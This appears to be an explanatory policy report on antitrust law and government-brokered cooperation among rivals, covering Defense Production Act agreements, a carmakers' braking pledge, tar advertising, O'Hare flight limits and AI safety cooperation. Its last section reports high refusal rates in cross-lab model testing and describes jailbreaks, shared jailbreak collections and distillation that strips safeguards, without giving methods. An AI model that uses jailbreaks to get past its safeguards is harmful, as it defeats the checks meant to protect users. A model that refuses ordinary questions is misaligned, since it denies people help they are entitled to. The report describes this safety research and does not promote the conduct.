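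FEMA (2020) announced on 12 May that it would hold a public meeting by telephone and internet on 21 May, and published a draft agreement two days before the meeting. The draft set up a committee of officials and companies under a senior FEMA executive. Committee members could exchange information about manufacturing problems and future demand, decide which supplies were most urgent, and cooperate in making, allocating and distributing them. They could also do anything else FEMA decided was necessary to deal with the pandemic's threat to national defence.

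This wide range of activities included some that antitrust law normally treats severely. For example, competing suppliers who decide together which hospitals get the available masks are allocating customers. The draft therefore limited the antitrust defence to actions that the committee's chair or another FEMA official oversaw and approved. The defence did not cover anything a company did before joining or after leaving.

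Companies could join only if FEMA invited them. At the May meeting, the medical device trade association AdvaMed asked to join the agreement, and a FEMA spokesperson replied that invitations would come "at the appropriate time", according to MedTech Dive.

The agreement took effect on 17 August 2020, after the Attorney General had made the required finding. In December 2020, FEMA activated the first plan of action, which covered personal protective equipment such as masks and gowns. It was still the only plan in mid-January 2021. The plan worked through subcommittees that each dealt with one type of equipment.

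How long the government took to protect companies depends on which protected action is counted as the first. Companies could rely on the defence at the public meeting on 21 May, 55 days after the executive order, but only for developing the agreement. The agreement came 143 days after the order. Companies could not carry out a joint plan for masks and gowns until more than eight months after the order, nearly nine months after the President declared the emergency. Hospitals had suffered some of their worst shortages of this equipment in the spring.

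Section 708's fixed waiting periods account for little of this time. FEMA already had its rules in place, and it gave nine days' notice of the May meeting when the Act required seven. Most of the time went on drafting the agreement, finalizing it and then repeating the process for a plan. Some of that work was useful, because a hasty agreement might have let the largest distributors decide who got scarce supplies. Officials had to consider such risks while also responding to the pandemic.

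Medical distributors cooperated before the agreement was in place. On 4 April 2020, eight days after the executive order, the Justice Department gave several of them a business review letter clearing their work with FEMA on importing and distributing protective equipment. The letter came much faster than the section 708 process, and the distributors went ahead even though it did not protect them from private suits. This suggests that a quick promise from the enforcers can be enough to get companies to cooperate when the government has asked for help and the purpose is obvious.

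#### What the agreement achieved

In its January 2021 fact sheet, *Voluntary Agreement With Private Industry To Respond To Pandemics*, FEMA reported that a wide range of distributors, manufacturers and industry associations had agreed to take part, but it did not name them or give a total. According to the freight news site FreightWaves, FEMA had been encouraging more companies to sign up since it published the agreement, so membership may still have been small when the first plan began.

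The members could discuss supply chains, how much each manufacturer could produce, and "pricing considerations". The last two are among the most sensitive things competitors can tell each other. A mask maker that knows its rivals are all running at full capacity also knows it can raise its price without losing many sales. But FEMA could not direct supplies sensibly without knowing who could make what, and a shortage is easier to fix when manufacturers can say openly which part they have run out of.

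FEMA wrote in general terms that the exchanges let the government and companies troubleshoot problems and coordinate deliveries. It did not estimate how many more masks or gowns the agreement had produced, or how much sooner they had arrived. Section 708 of the Act requires the sponsor to report to Congress every year on what each agreement has contributed.

Even detailed production figures would be hard to interpret, because the government was also using its other powers at the time, including priority orders for protective equipment and ventilators. In 2021 Congress also provided $10 billion for pandemic work under the Act, according to *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, a Congressional Research Service report. High prices also gave manufacturers a reason to expand. If masks were plentiful by 2021, the voluntary agreement, which came late, was only one of several possible causes.

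Some evidence suggests that FEMA struggled with its role. The Congressional Research Service reports that some members of Congress doubted whether the agency was equipped to run or coordinate the use of the Act in a pandemic. FEMA acknowledged that it might not have had enough properly trained staff, which may have added to confusion among federal agencies. These criticisms concern FEMA's use of the Act as a whole, but a shortage of trained staff would be particularly damaging under section 708, because it depends on officials to approve and supervise each step.

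In late May 2021, FEMA announced four more plans, for test kits, drugs, medical devices and medical gases (*Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act*, 2021). A later plan covered moving medical supplies by different kinds of transport. In spring 2022 FEMA (2022) was still scheduling two-hour meetings under the agreement, but in May it cancelled a series of meetings on the transport plan (*Meetings To Implement Pandemic Response Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708*, 2022).

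The agreement, which FEMA intended for pandemics in general as well as for COVID-19, was due to expire in August 2025. FEMA could have renewed it with the Attorney General's approval but does not appear to have done so. If the agreement lapsed, medical suppliers in the next pandemic would have to start again with a presidential finding, although they could reuse the old text. The sealift agreement is more useful partly because the government has kept renewing it between crises.

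### Nuclear fuel and munitions

The government used section 708 again in 2025, this time to address a shortage that had built up over many years. American nuclear power stations rely on foreign suppliers for much of their enriched uranium. In May, President Trump issued Executive Order 14302, which told the Secretary of Energy to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies. The Energy Department announced a consortium in August (*Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain*, 2025).

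The Energy Department gave the public only a week to comment on the draft agreement, from 17 to 24 November, according to its notice *DPA Consortium Voluntary Agreement Open for Public Comment* (2025). The Justice Department's finding on the agreement appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 19 December. The Energy Department then revised the agreement and drew up three plans of action, which the Justice Department cleared in April 2026.

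| Step | Pandemic supplies | Nuclear fuel |
|---|---|---|
| President's executive order | 27 March 2020 | 23 May 2025 |
| Draft agreement | 19 May 2020 | 17 November 2025 |
| Approved agreement | 17 August 2020 | 19 December 2025 |
| First plan of action | December 2020 | April 2026 |
| Time from order to first plan | More than 8 months | 11 months |

The nuclear agreement went from draft to approval in about a month, while the pandemic agreement took three. The nuclear process was still slower overall, because the Energy Department took almost six months to produce a draft and another four to get from the agreement to the plans. The delay mattered less for nuclear fuel, because companies need years to build an enrichment plant and no reactor was about to run out of fuel.

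By April 2026 the consortium included 90 companies, according to Nuclear News' *DOE consortium begins new initiative aimed at growing fuel cycle* (2026). Its three committees cover uranium mining, conversion and enrichment; making fuel, using it in reactors and recycling it; and workers, supply chains and finance. The consortium therefore brings together companies that sell fuel and companies that buy it. An enrichment company could learn how much fuel its customers will need, which could help it build a plant. Sellers could also learn what their rivals plan to charge, which is one reason for an official to attend its meetings.

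The Justice Department's notice clearing the plans, in the Federal Register (2026), repeats the statutory finding that a less anticompetitive plan would not reasonably achieve the purpose, but gives no reasons. Nobody outside the government can tell from it whether officials considered a narrower plan, such as one without a finance subcommittee, or if so, why they rejected it. This makes the requirement to publish a finding a weaker check than it first appears.

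The consortium has produced few results so far. In April 2026 the Energy Department launched a campaign of 60-day work periods, with goals for 2033 that include a secure domestic fuel supply and faster construction of advanced reactors. Those goals also depend on licences, investors and electricity prices, so the agreement's effect will be as hard to isolate as that of the pandemic agreement.

A third use is at an earlier stage. On 11 June 2026 President Trump found that weaknesses in the munitions industry, including limited production capacity and fragile supply chains, might impair the country's ability to make missiles and other weapons. His determination (Federal Register, 2026) authorises the Secretary of War to develop voluntary agreements, though the Secretary must still consult the Attorney General and the FTC before approaching companies. The Washington Times (2026) reports that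 officials described the move as a way for defence companies to cooperate on goals such as rapid missile production when antitrust law might otherwise prevent it.

In all these cases the companies and the government broadly wanted the same thing, since mask makers, uranium companies and missile manufacturers earn money by selling more and officials wanted them to produce more. Officials can also check fairly easily whether a ship arrived or a factory increased its output. Neither is always true of cooperation on safety. A company may prefer to keep a hazard quiet or postpone an expensive safeguard, as the carmakers did when they agreed to wait for each other. An official who sits in on companies' safety discussions needs to understand the technology well enough to recognise a bad excuse.

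Section 708 agreements have not yet tested this. None of the main ones was meant for safety research, and the 1951 credit programme is a distant precedent for restraint, because lenders were limiting inflation and did not have to judge whether a product was dangerous. The agreements do show that competitors will share sensitive information under government supervision, and that an agreement is likely to miss the first months of an emergency if officials start drafting it after the emergency has begun.

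### Is the Act still in force?

Congress exempted section 708 and three other sections of the Defense Production Act from the Act's expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Section 708 therefore remained law when most of the Act lapsed in October and November 2025.

Congress has since extended the Act's temporary parts for short periods, first to 30 January 2026 and then to 30 September. In September it passed a stopgap spending law that extends them again, to 11 December 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The President signed the law on 2 September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

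Another lapse would not end the nuclear fuel agreement, but it could complicate a new one because the Act's broad definition of national defence is in a section that expires. If the President made a finding about a pandemic or a power cut during a lapse, an opponent could argue that "national defense" again had its ordinary, more military meaning. Courts might well reject that argument, but a company deciding whether to rely on the legal defence would have to consider it.

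The DPA Modernization Act, a House bill, would extend the temporary parts to 30 September 2031 and add public health emergencies to the definition. It would also let FEMA appoint one person to deal with manufacturers for the whole federal government during such an emergency, which might prevent some of the confusion of 2020. The House Committee on Financial Services approved the bill 41 to 0 in April 2026. By mid-August no senator had introduced a companion bill.

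## What happened when governments brokered limits or deadlines among rivals?

The results depended largely on whether a company could still gain by doing more than the agreement required. In 2016 twenty carmakers promised to make automatic emergency braking standard by 2022, and all of them did, some years early. In 1960 cigarette makers agreed to stop advertising tar levels, which then fell much more slowly. When airlines schedule more flights than an airport can handle, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can negotiate with each one separately and then order cuts, so the rivals make no agreement with one another.

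| | Automatic braking, 2016 | Tar advertising, 1960 | Flights at Chicago O'Hare, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the target? | Carmakers, the road-safety regulator and an insurers' institute | The FTC | The FAA |
| Could a company go further alone? | Yes, and it could advertise the fact | It could reduce tar but not advertise the reduction | It could fly less than its limit, but not more |
| Who checked? | Companies reported every year, and the regulator and the institute published the results | The FTC, which could sue over an advertisement | The FAA, which could seek up to $75,000 for each extra flight |

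### A deadline for automatic brakes

An automatic emergency braking system uses radar or cameras to detect vehicles ahead, and applies the brakes if a crash is imminent and the driver does nothing. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) brokered a commitment among carmakers to install these systems. Ten carmakers joined in September 2015. By March 2016 twenty had joined, and together they sold more than 99 per cent of new cars and light trucks in the United States.

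The terms appear in NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking* (2017), a notice in which the agency refused to start work on a binding rule. Each company would fit a collision warning and automatic braking to virtually all its cars and lighter trucks by 1 September 2022, and to heavier pickups and vans by September 2025. InsuranceNewsNet's *Two more automakers cross finish line in race to fulfill automatic braking* explains that, for the lighter vehicles, "virtually all" meant at least 95 per cent of production in the year starting on the deadline. A company could therefore keep its promise as late as August 2023.

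The braking commitment set a deadline but let each carmaker move sooner, whereas the smog understanding had set a common date, so a company that was ready had to wait for the rest. Under the braking commitment, carmakers moved at very different speeds. By August 2018, ten of them had put the system on more than half of their new vehicles, and Tesla had put it on all of them. A year later, NHTSA announced that Tesla, Volvo, Audi and Mercedes had already met the commitment.

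| Production year ending in August | Carmakers that had met the 95 per cent target | Carmakers still well behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | Five below half |
| 2021 | 12 | Five below three-quarters, including Stellantis at 43 per cent |
| 2022 | 15 | General Motors at 73 per cent, Maserati at 71 per cent |
| 2023 | 20 | None |

The carmakers that finished early might have installed the brakes without promising to. NHTSA had decided to list the technology in its public safety information from the 2018 model year, and IIHS and Consumer Reports were explaining its benefits to buyers, so a carmaker could expect some credit for installing it early.

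The deadline probably mattered more to the companies that were furthest behind. Stellantis went from fitting autobrake on 43 per cent of its vehicles to more than 95 per cent in a single year, according to IIHS's *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal* (2022). IIHS's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles* (2023) reports that General Motors, Jaguar Land Rover, Maserati and Porsche also raised their shares sharply in the final year. The president of IIHS took a similarly fast increase in 2021 as proof that companies can introduce safety features quickly. It also suggests that they could have met an earlier deadline. The delay meant more crashes, because IIHS research found that collision warnings and autobrake together halved the number of rear crashes, according to Claims Journal.

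#### Did the promise save time?

Carmakers and regulators estimated that the commitment would fit cars with automatic brakes three years sooner than a binding rule, according to an article on the website of Consumer Watchdog, a group that opposed the arrangement. That estimate is plausible but uncertain. NHTSA wrote that a rule often takes six to ten years from the first research until every new vehicle complies. If the agency had started in January 2016, when consumer groups asked it to, all new cars would have complied between early 2022 and early 2026. The September 2022 deadline therefore saved between zero and a little over three years. The agency had already done some of the research, which suggests the saving was nearer the lower end.

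The comparison also leaves out differences between the carmakers' promise and the rule the consumer groups petitioned for. The groups wanted a third system that the carmakers had not promised, dynamic brake support, which adds force when a driver brakes too gently. They also argued that the commitment omitted some of the tests in NHTSA's own rating programme and used easier versions of others. Clarence Ditlow, who ran one of the groups, called the deal "inadequate, unenforceable and expensive" in a statement from the Center for Auto Safety (2016). He wanted a test at 40 miles an hour and objected that carmakers could keep selling the brakes as a costly option until 2022.

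Consumer Watchdog's complaint that NHTSA had negotiated behind closed doors was only partly fair. NHTSA published minutes of the meetings, and the consumer groups had their own meeting on 29 January 2016. But ten companies had already signed up by then, so the critics had little chance to influence the basic design.

The more serious criticism was that the promise would delay regulation, and NHTSA's conduct supports this. The agency was supposed to answer the petition within 120 days but took a year. Joan Claybrook, who had run NHTSA under President Carter, joined a lawsuit to force an answer. When the agency denied the petition in January 2017, it gave the carmakers' commitment as one of its reasons. It also argued that a detailed rule might hold back better versions of a fast-changing technology, which was a reasonable concern about software that was still new.

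Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA had issued one by July 2024. The carmakers' trade association petitioned the agency to reconsider the standard, and that month a coalition that included the American Public Health Association, several insurers and the Center for Auto Safety urged it to reject the petition. Every company in the commitment had fulfilled it by then, so the industry's objection suggests that the new standard demanded considerably more. The commitment probably brought a basic system to the slower companies' customers earlier, but probably also delayed a stronger requirement for everyone.

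### The end of the "tar derby"

The 1960 arrangement stopped companies from telling customers about an improvement. In 1957 a group of American health organisations concluded that smoking was a cause of lung cancer. Magazine tests that year showed that many filter cigarettes produced at least as much tar as unfiltered ones. Cigarette makers responded by improving their filters and advertising the results, a contest that people in the trade called the tar derby. A 1959 advertisement announced that "Today's Marlboro" had 22 per cent less tar.

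The fullest account is by an FTC staff economist, Calfee (1985), in *Cigarette Advertising, Health Information and Regulation Before 1970*. The best yearly figures he found are for nicotine, and the researchers who produced them assumed that tar fell roughly in proportion. The average cigarette sold contained 3.01 milligrams of nicotine in 1955, 2.76 in 1957 and 1.82 in 1959, a fall of about 40 per cent, with roughly four-fifths of it in the last two years. A separate estimate for tar itself showed a smaller drop, about 25 per cent between 1954 and 1960.

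Near the end of 1959 the FTC told each cigarette manufacturer that it would treat any statement about low tar as a health claim, which would require scientific evidence that less tar meant less disease. No company could have supplied that evidence, because low-tar cigarettes were new and lung cancer develops slowly. The first such evidence came in the 1970s. In February 1960 the FTC's chairman, Earl Kintner, announced that all the cigarette makers had agreed to drop their claims about filters, as Time reported. The six large manufacturers filed a sworn pledge with the agency.

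A company could still sell a cigarette with less tar, but it could no longer advertise the tar level, which had been its main way of attracting customers. One advertiser compared this to building a better mousetrap when "you can't mention mice or traps". The change mostly hurt smaller companies that had just introduced low-tar brands. Brown and Williamson, which depended heavily on filter cigarettes, resisted before giving in. The two largest companies, Reynolds and American Tobacco, had never advertised tar levels, so they had little to change.

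The decline in tar then slowed. Average nicotine rose slightly in 1960, to 1.93 milligrams. In 1963 Reader's Digest tested filter cigarettes and found them little changed since 1961, which it blamed on the advertising ban. The averages kept falling a little, apparently because smokers were switching brands. In 1964 American Tobacco printed tar and nicotine figures on packets of a new brand, Carlton, but it removed them when the industry's own advertising code took effect the next year.

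In 1966 the FTC reversed its policy. It began publishing its own tar ratings in 1967, and in 1970 the companies pledged to print them in their advertisements. Tar and nicotine fell by roughly 40 per cent over the 14 years from 1967 to 1981. Nicotine had fallen by about the same proportion in the late 1950s alone.

Calfee concludes that the 1960 agreement ended a race that was making cigarettes less harmful. The timing fits, but the data for 1961 to 1966 are poor. Progress would probably have slowed somewhat anyway, because the companies had started with filters that barely worked and could make the easiest improvements first. His stronger evidence is the response to the Surgeon General's report of 1964, which gave smokers a new reason to want less tar, much as the cancer findings of 1957 had. The companies advertised taste instead, and there was no comparable fall in tar.

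#### Were the tar figures worth having?

Defenders of the agreement reply that the advertisements misled smokers. Companies measured tar in different ways, so buyers could not reliably compare brands. This was a good reason to standardise the test, but a weaker reason to ban the figures. The FTC held a conference on testing in February 1958, and press reports described the scientists there as satisfied with the existing methods. Later that year the agency decided that no reliable uniform method existed, and it did not settle on one until 1967.

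A cigarette with a low rating on the standard test could still give smokers a much higher dose, because the testing machine smoked every cigarette the same way and people do not. Many later low-tar cigarettes had small holes that let in air and diluted the smoke, and smokers often covered the holes. *FTC Acts to Prevent Tobacco Industry*, by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, reports that the FTC eventually withdrew the guidance that had allowed companies to advertise the ratings, and accuses the companies of marketing "light" and "low-tar" cigarettes deceptively. Calfee acknowledged that ratings could understate the dose but thought this mattered less in the 1950s, when manufacturers had physically removed tar from the smoke.

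Low-tar advertising may also have reassured people who would otherwise have quit. Cigarette sales fell in 1953 and 1954, when companies' advertisements played on the fear of cancer, but rose quickly during the tar derby. Nicotine consumption per person fell despite the higher sales, at least as machines measured it.

It is therefore fairly clear that the agreement weakened competition to reduce tar, but much less clear that it harmed smokers' health. By 1985 researchers generally accepted that lower tar reduced the risk of lung cancer and a few other cancers, but they had not reached the same conclusion about heart disease. Rivals that compete on a safety score will improve the score, but this helps the public only if a better score means less danger.

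### Flight limits at O'Hare

An agreement between airlines to fly less would ordinarily restrict output and therefore be per se illegal. Since 2003, the Transportation Secretary has been able to ask airlines to discuss such cuts with the FAA when an airport is severely congested. The U.S. Code section *Delay reduction actions* contains no antitrust exemption. It requires each airline to make its offer to the head of the FAA "rather than to another carrier". The FAA must announce its targets at least 48 hours before the meeting and publish a transcript within three business days after the meeting ends.

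In early 2004 American Airlines and United Airlines jointly agreed to cut their flights at Chicago O'Hare by 5 per cent during certain hours, to avoid a meeting called by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA turned their agreement into an order, but delays continued. That summer the FAA called a meeting and ordered a further cut of 2.5 per cent.

The two airlines were competing for space at O'Hare again in 2026. The airport's lease awards gates partly according to how many flights an airline flew in an earlier year, which gives each airline a reason to schedule more flights. Airlines planned up to 3,080 take-offs and landings a day for the summer, compared with a peak of about 2,680 the year before. Construction was already slowing traffic, and in summer 2025 only about 56 per cent of flights had left on time.

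#### How the FAA kept the airlines apart

The FAA proposed a limit of 2,800 flights a day and met the airlines on 4 March 2026, without reaching agreement. It then lowered the target to 2,608 and called them back for 19 March. The meeting notice, FAA's *Operating Limitations at Chicago O'Hare International Airport* (2026), describes the procedure:

1. The FAA gives every airline the same list of planned flights and limits for each half-hour, without naming the airlines. On the sample day, 133 flights were due between 7:00 and 7:30 in the morning and the limit was 84, so 49 had to move or disappear.
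2. Each airline meets officials alone and offers to cancel or move a specific number of flights. It may not discuss its prices, routes or marketing plans.
3. The FAA adds up the offers and gives everyone a revised list, again without names. It can repeat these steps, and it can privately give an airline its own target.
4. The FAA decides on the cuts and publishes them as an order.

An airline may fear giving up flights while its rival keeps its own. The rules for offers address this by letting an airline make its offer conditional on the FAA achieving a stated overall reduction, though not on cuts by a particular competitor. For example, American could offer to drop ten flights between 7:00 and 7:30 on condition that the FAA removed all 49, without learning what United had offered.

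An official from the Justice Department's antitrust division observed the sessions on 19 March. According to the FAA's transcript, *Chicago O’Hare International Airport (ORD) Scheduling Reduction Meeting* (2026), a government lawyer opened the day by warning the airlines not to discuss flight reductions in front of one another. Escorts then took each airline's team to its own session.

The Justice Department had written beforehand that it was "not presently inclined" to sue airlines that followed the procedure. Like a business review letter, that statement did not bind private plaintiffs. But a plaintiff would struggle to prove a conspiracy among companies that had never exchanged offers and were obeying a government order.

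#### Who gained and lost

The procedure prevented bargaining between the airlines, but not a dispute over how the FAA should divide the cuts. The agency based each airline's share on its approved schedule for summer 2025. United objected that it had gained gates since then, and one of its executives called the plan "an existential crisis". The FAA replied in its final order (Federal Register, 2026) that using the 2026 schedules would encourage airlines to file unrealistic ones in future to improve their bargaining position. Any regulator that limits rivals in proportion to their plans has this problem, because companies with larger plans get higher limits.

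The airlines never agreed on a voluntary plan, so the FAA imposed a final limit of 2,708 flights a day from 17 May to 24 October. Its March target had been slightly lower, but the FAA raised it after the city's aviation department showed that construction would cause less disruption than in 2025. An airline needed the FAA's written approval to move a flight to another half-hour.

Using the previous year's shares also protected the airlines that were already large. Spirit, a low-cost airline, had asked the FAA to direct the cuts at the two dominant carriers because Spirit had already halved its own flights at O'Hare. The FAA declined because it wanted to preserve the existing competitive balance. United indefinitely postponed ten new routes from O'Hare (Russell, 2026, *United adds 2 San Francisco routes, indefinitely postpones Chicago expansion*).

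It is hard to tell how much the limit reduced delays. Shepardson (2026), in *FAA extends flight cuts at Chicago O’Hare for another year*, reported that O'Hare still had significant delays in early summer because of runway work and bad weather. They might have been worse without the limit. The airport also broke its summer passenger record, so the limit did not stop it from serving more people.

The Justice Department had asked the FAA to announce when the airport no longer needed the limit. In July the FAA instead extended it to the end of October 2027. Both large airlines praised the decision, including United, which had fought the original plan four months earlier. They may have wanted fewer delays, but a cap on flights also spares each of them an expensive race against the other and makes it harder for a smaller airline to expand. By the end of the summer United warned that the restrictions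 could last until 2034, according to CBS News' *Chicago O'Hare Airport breaks summer passenger record*.

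## How far can AI developers already share risk information and test together?

AI developers can already warn each other about flaws in their models, test each other's released products and fund safety research together, and the largest American developers do. Antitrust law makes this cooperation slower to set up and probably discourages some of it, especially joint action against companies that copy American models. Antitrust law is a weaker explanation for why the known tests between rivals have covered only released models, because developers are also secretive towards testers who do not compete with them.

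### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The main formal channel is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude) set up in July 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, told a House subcommittee that the Forum had put more than $10 million into security research and evaluations (*Testimony of Chris Meserole*, 2026).

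In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to exchange information about risks from the most capable models. They had spent about a year working out its scope with their technical experts and lawyers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers:

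- **vulnerabilities**, such as jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safeguards;
- **threats**, meaning attempts to break into a model or manipulate it, and who may be behind them;
- **capabilities of concern**, such as an ability to help develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the channel to write guidance on requests that could serve either a legitimate or a dangerous purpose. The Forum did not say how many warnings members had exchanged or how many safeguards they had changed as a result, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much the channel achieves.

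Suppose an engineer at one member company finds a string of characters that makes its model ignore its safeguards, and suspects that a rival's model has the same weakness. Passing on the string carries little antitrust risk, because it does not affect either company's prices or output and it helps the rival sell a safer product. The risk rises if the engineer adds that the company will postpone its next release by six weeks to fix the problem, because the rival then knows it has six more weeks before it must compete with that release. The 1969 smog decree was stricter than ordinary law. It restricted the sharing of unpublished information about applied work, so it would probably have stopped the carmakers from sharing even a technical fix.

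Warnings about dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A developer that reports that its unreleased model can plan a cyberattack also reveals roughly how advanced the model is. Under the government's theory in the smog case, this knowledge lets every company slow to the pace of the slowest. It might equally lead a rival to speed up. Either way, the information is valuable, so the developer has a commercial reason to say little, whatever its lawyers advise.

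The Forum also leaves out some important companies. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that neither Elon Musk's SpaceXAI nor any startup is a member. The Forum said in February that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

### Testing each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface for software developers and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards that would have interfered with the tests.

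The companies' models had different weaknesses. The Claude models were at least as good as OpenAI's best at keeping hidden instructions secret from users, but they generally resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke factual errors, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused less often and made more mistakes. OpenAI also found it useful that some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects OpenAI had not prioritised, such as whistleblowing.

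This was a fairly easy case, legally and commercially. The models were already on sale, so the tests came too late to affect any decision to release them. OpenAI had even launched their successor, GPT-5, before the companies published the results on 27 August. OpenAI also warned against sweeping conclusions, partly because each company knew its own models better than its rival's.

Testing a model before release would be more valuable because the developer could still fix it or hold it back. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the two companies may have tested only public models because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

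OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a more formal arrangement in 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Their lawyers discussed a binding contract for a series of tests, according to a summary of that report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*. Each company would have tested only models that the other already sold, and each promised not to keep the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026), an article on an investors' site, relays a report that they abandoned the deal "for unknown reasons".

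Fear of antitrust law does not explain this well, because the companies had openly done much the same thing a year earlier. The promise about data suggests another worry, that a rival testing a model could train its own model on the many answers it collected. Ehsan adds a concern about liability, which Musk had also raised. If a company released a model after a rival had warned it in writing, anyone the model later harmed could use the warning in court. Nobody outside the companies knows whether these concerns ended the talks, but an antitrust exemption would not have removed either concern.

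### Sharing information about distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a more capable one, and developers often do it legitimately with their own models. In early 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each described large campaigns to distill their models in violation of their terms of service. Meserole told Congress that the copy acquires the original's abilities but not its safeguards. According to Just Security, he also said that distillation had helped cut the American lead over foreign models from 12–18 months to 4–6 months.

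A single company may see only part of a campaign. Suppose a foreign developer opens 1,000 accounts at each of three American companies and divides its questions equally among the companies. Each company sees only accounts that could belong to ordinary heavy users. The companies could recognise the campaign more easily if they compared account details, network addresses and patterns of questions.

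OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information for this purpose through the Forum by April 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited by the International Center for Law & Economics. They were unsure how much they could lawfully tell each other. In June, Meserole testified that antitrust law had made Forum members cautious even about discussing ways to detect copying, and that they had not yet discussed countermeasures. Some American companies have at least worked together on detecting distillation, so Just Security's claim that they are not collaborating to stop it is a little too strong.

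Companies face less legal risk when they detect a copier together than when they jointly block one. If one company reports a suspicious account, its rivals can each decide on their own to block it without making any agreement about whom to serve. But if they all promise to block it, a court may treat their agreement to refuse a customer as an illegal boycott. A mistake could then cut an innocent business off from every leading supplier. Blocking copiers together would also protect the companies from cheaper competitors, so a court would have good reason to examine the agreement closely.

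### Does antitrust fear hold back more?

The evidence that legal risk deters cooperation is strongest for distillation. The companies would all profit from stopping it, so secrecy and rivalry explain less of their hesitation than they do for other safety work. Meserole's testimony is also unusually specific, because he identified a conversation that had not taken place and gave antitrust law as the reason.

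The rest of the evidence is more general. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how developers can work together on safety standards. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers often blame their companies' lawyers off the record. A lawyer may need to study the facts of each proposed exchange, and a busy researcher may decide that asking permission is not worth the trouble. This explanation is plausible but hard to check because companies do not publish their lawyers' advice.

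Many of the people making these claims also want the law to change. The Just Security article was written by people who had drafted a legislative proposal to protect such cooperation. In his written testimony, Meserole asked for clear guidance but declined to promote particular policies. He wanted clarity about export controls as well as antitrust law, so antitrust protection alone would not remove all the legal uncertainty.

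The agencies withdrew their 2000 collaboration guidelines in December 2024, which probably made lawyers more cautious. According to the law firm Cadwalader, the agencies said the guidelines had fallen behind later court decisions and relied on outdated methods of analysis. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented.

But the Forum's members signed their sharing agreement only three months after the withdrawal, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. In a 2024 analysis quoted by Just Security, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that without guidance or a safe harbor, company lawyers were unlikely to allow any significant cooperation between ordinary employees. That prediction now looks too pessimistic, although both projects were formal arrangements rather than casual contact between researchers. The old guidelines would not have given the Forum's members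 much certainty anyway, because the six companies together are almost certainly too large for the general safe harbor.

Some lawyers think current law leaves plenty of room for safety cooperation. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers can do more together than the debate over an exemption suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Several experts on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel thought ordinary antitrust principles could handle legitimate cooperation, and one suggested using a standard-setting organisation. The Chamber had asked them about slowing or coordinating releases, which is legally riskier than sharing a warning. Even Just Security accepts that the law presumably permits some sharing of security information.

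Enforcers have not ruled out safety cooperation either. In September 2026 a senior American official said they needed to hear more about possible collaborations before deciding whether these were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Developers may not yet have given the agencies detailed plans to judge.

Secrecy explains the lack of tests before release better than antitrust law does. Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they worry about trade secrets, according to a Reuters report described in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). Antitrust law gives the companies no reason to be wary of independent evaluators, who don't compete with them. A developer that worries about what an evaluator will reveal is unlikely to give its closest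 rival an unreleased model, even with complete legal protection.

Technical methods may reduce this problem. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments to evaluate proprietary models. If such a system can run one company's private test on another's private model without exposing either, rivals could check each other's models before release and reveal less, though they would still learn something from the results.

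### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies made a similar complaint about cybersecurity more than a decade ago. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats, especially with competitors, because advisers had warned them of antitrust risks. That April the agencies said in a joint statement that antitrust law did not, and should not, prevent legitimate sharing. Just Security, which recounts this history, notes that the statement could not protect companies from private lawsuits or claims under state law.

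Congress added that protection 20 months later in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats or defences, or help each other, for a cybersecurity purpose. For example, a bank that finds malicious software on its computers can send rival banks the software's digital fingerprint and help them remove it. The Act does not permit price-fixing or boycotts, so the banks could not use these exchanges to agree on their fees.

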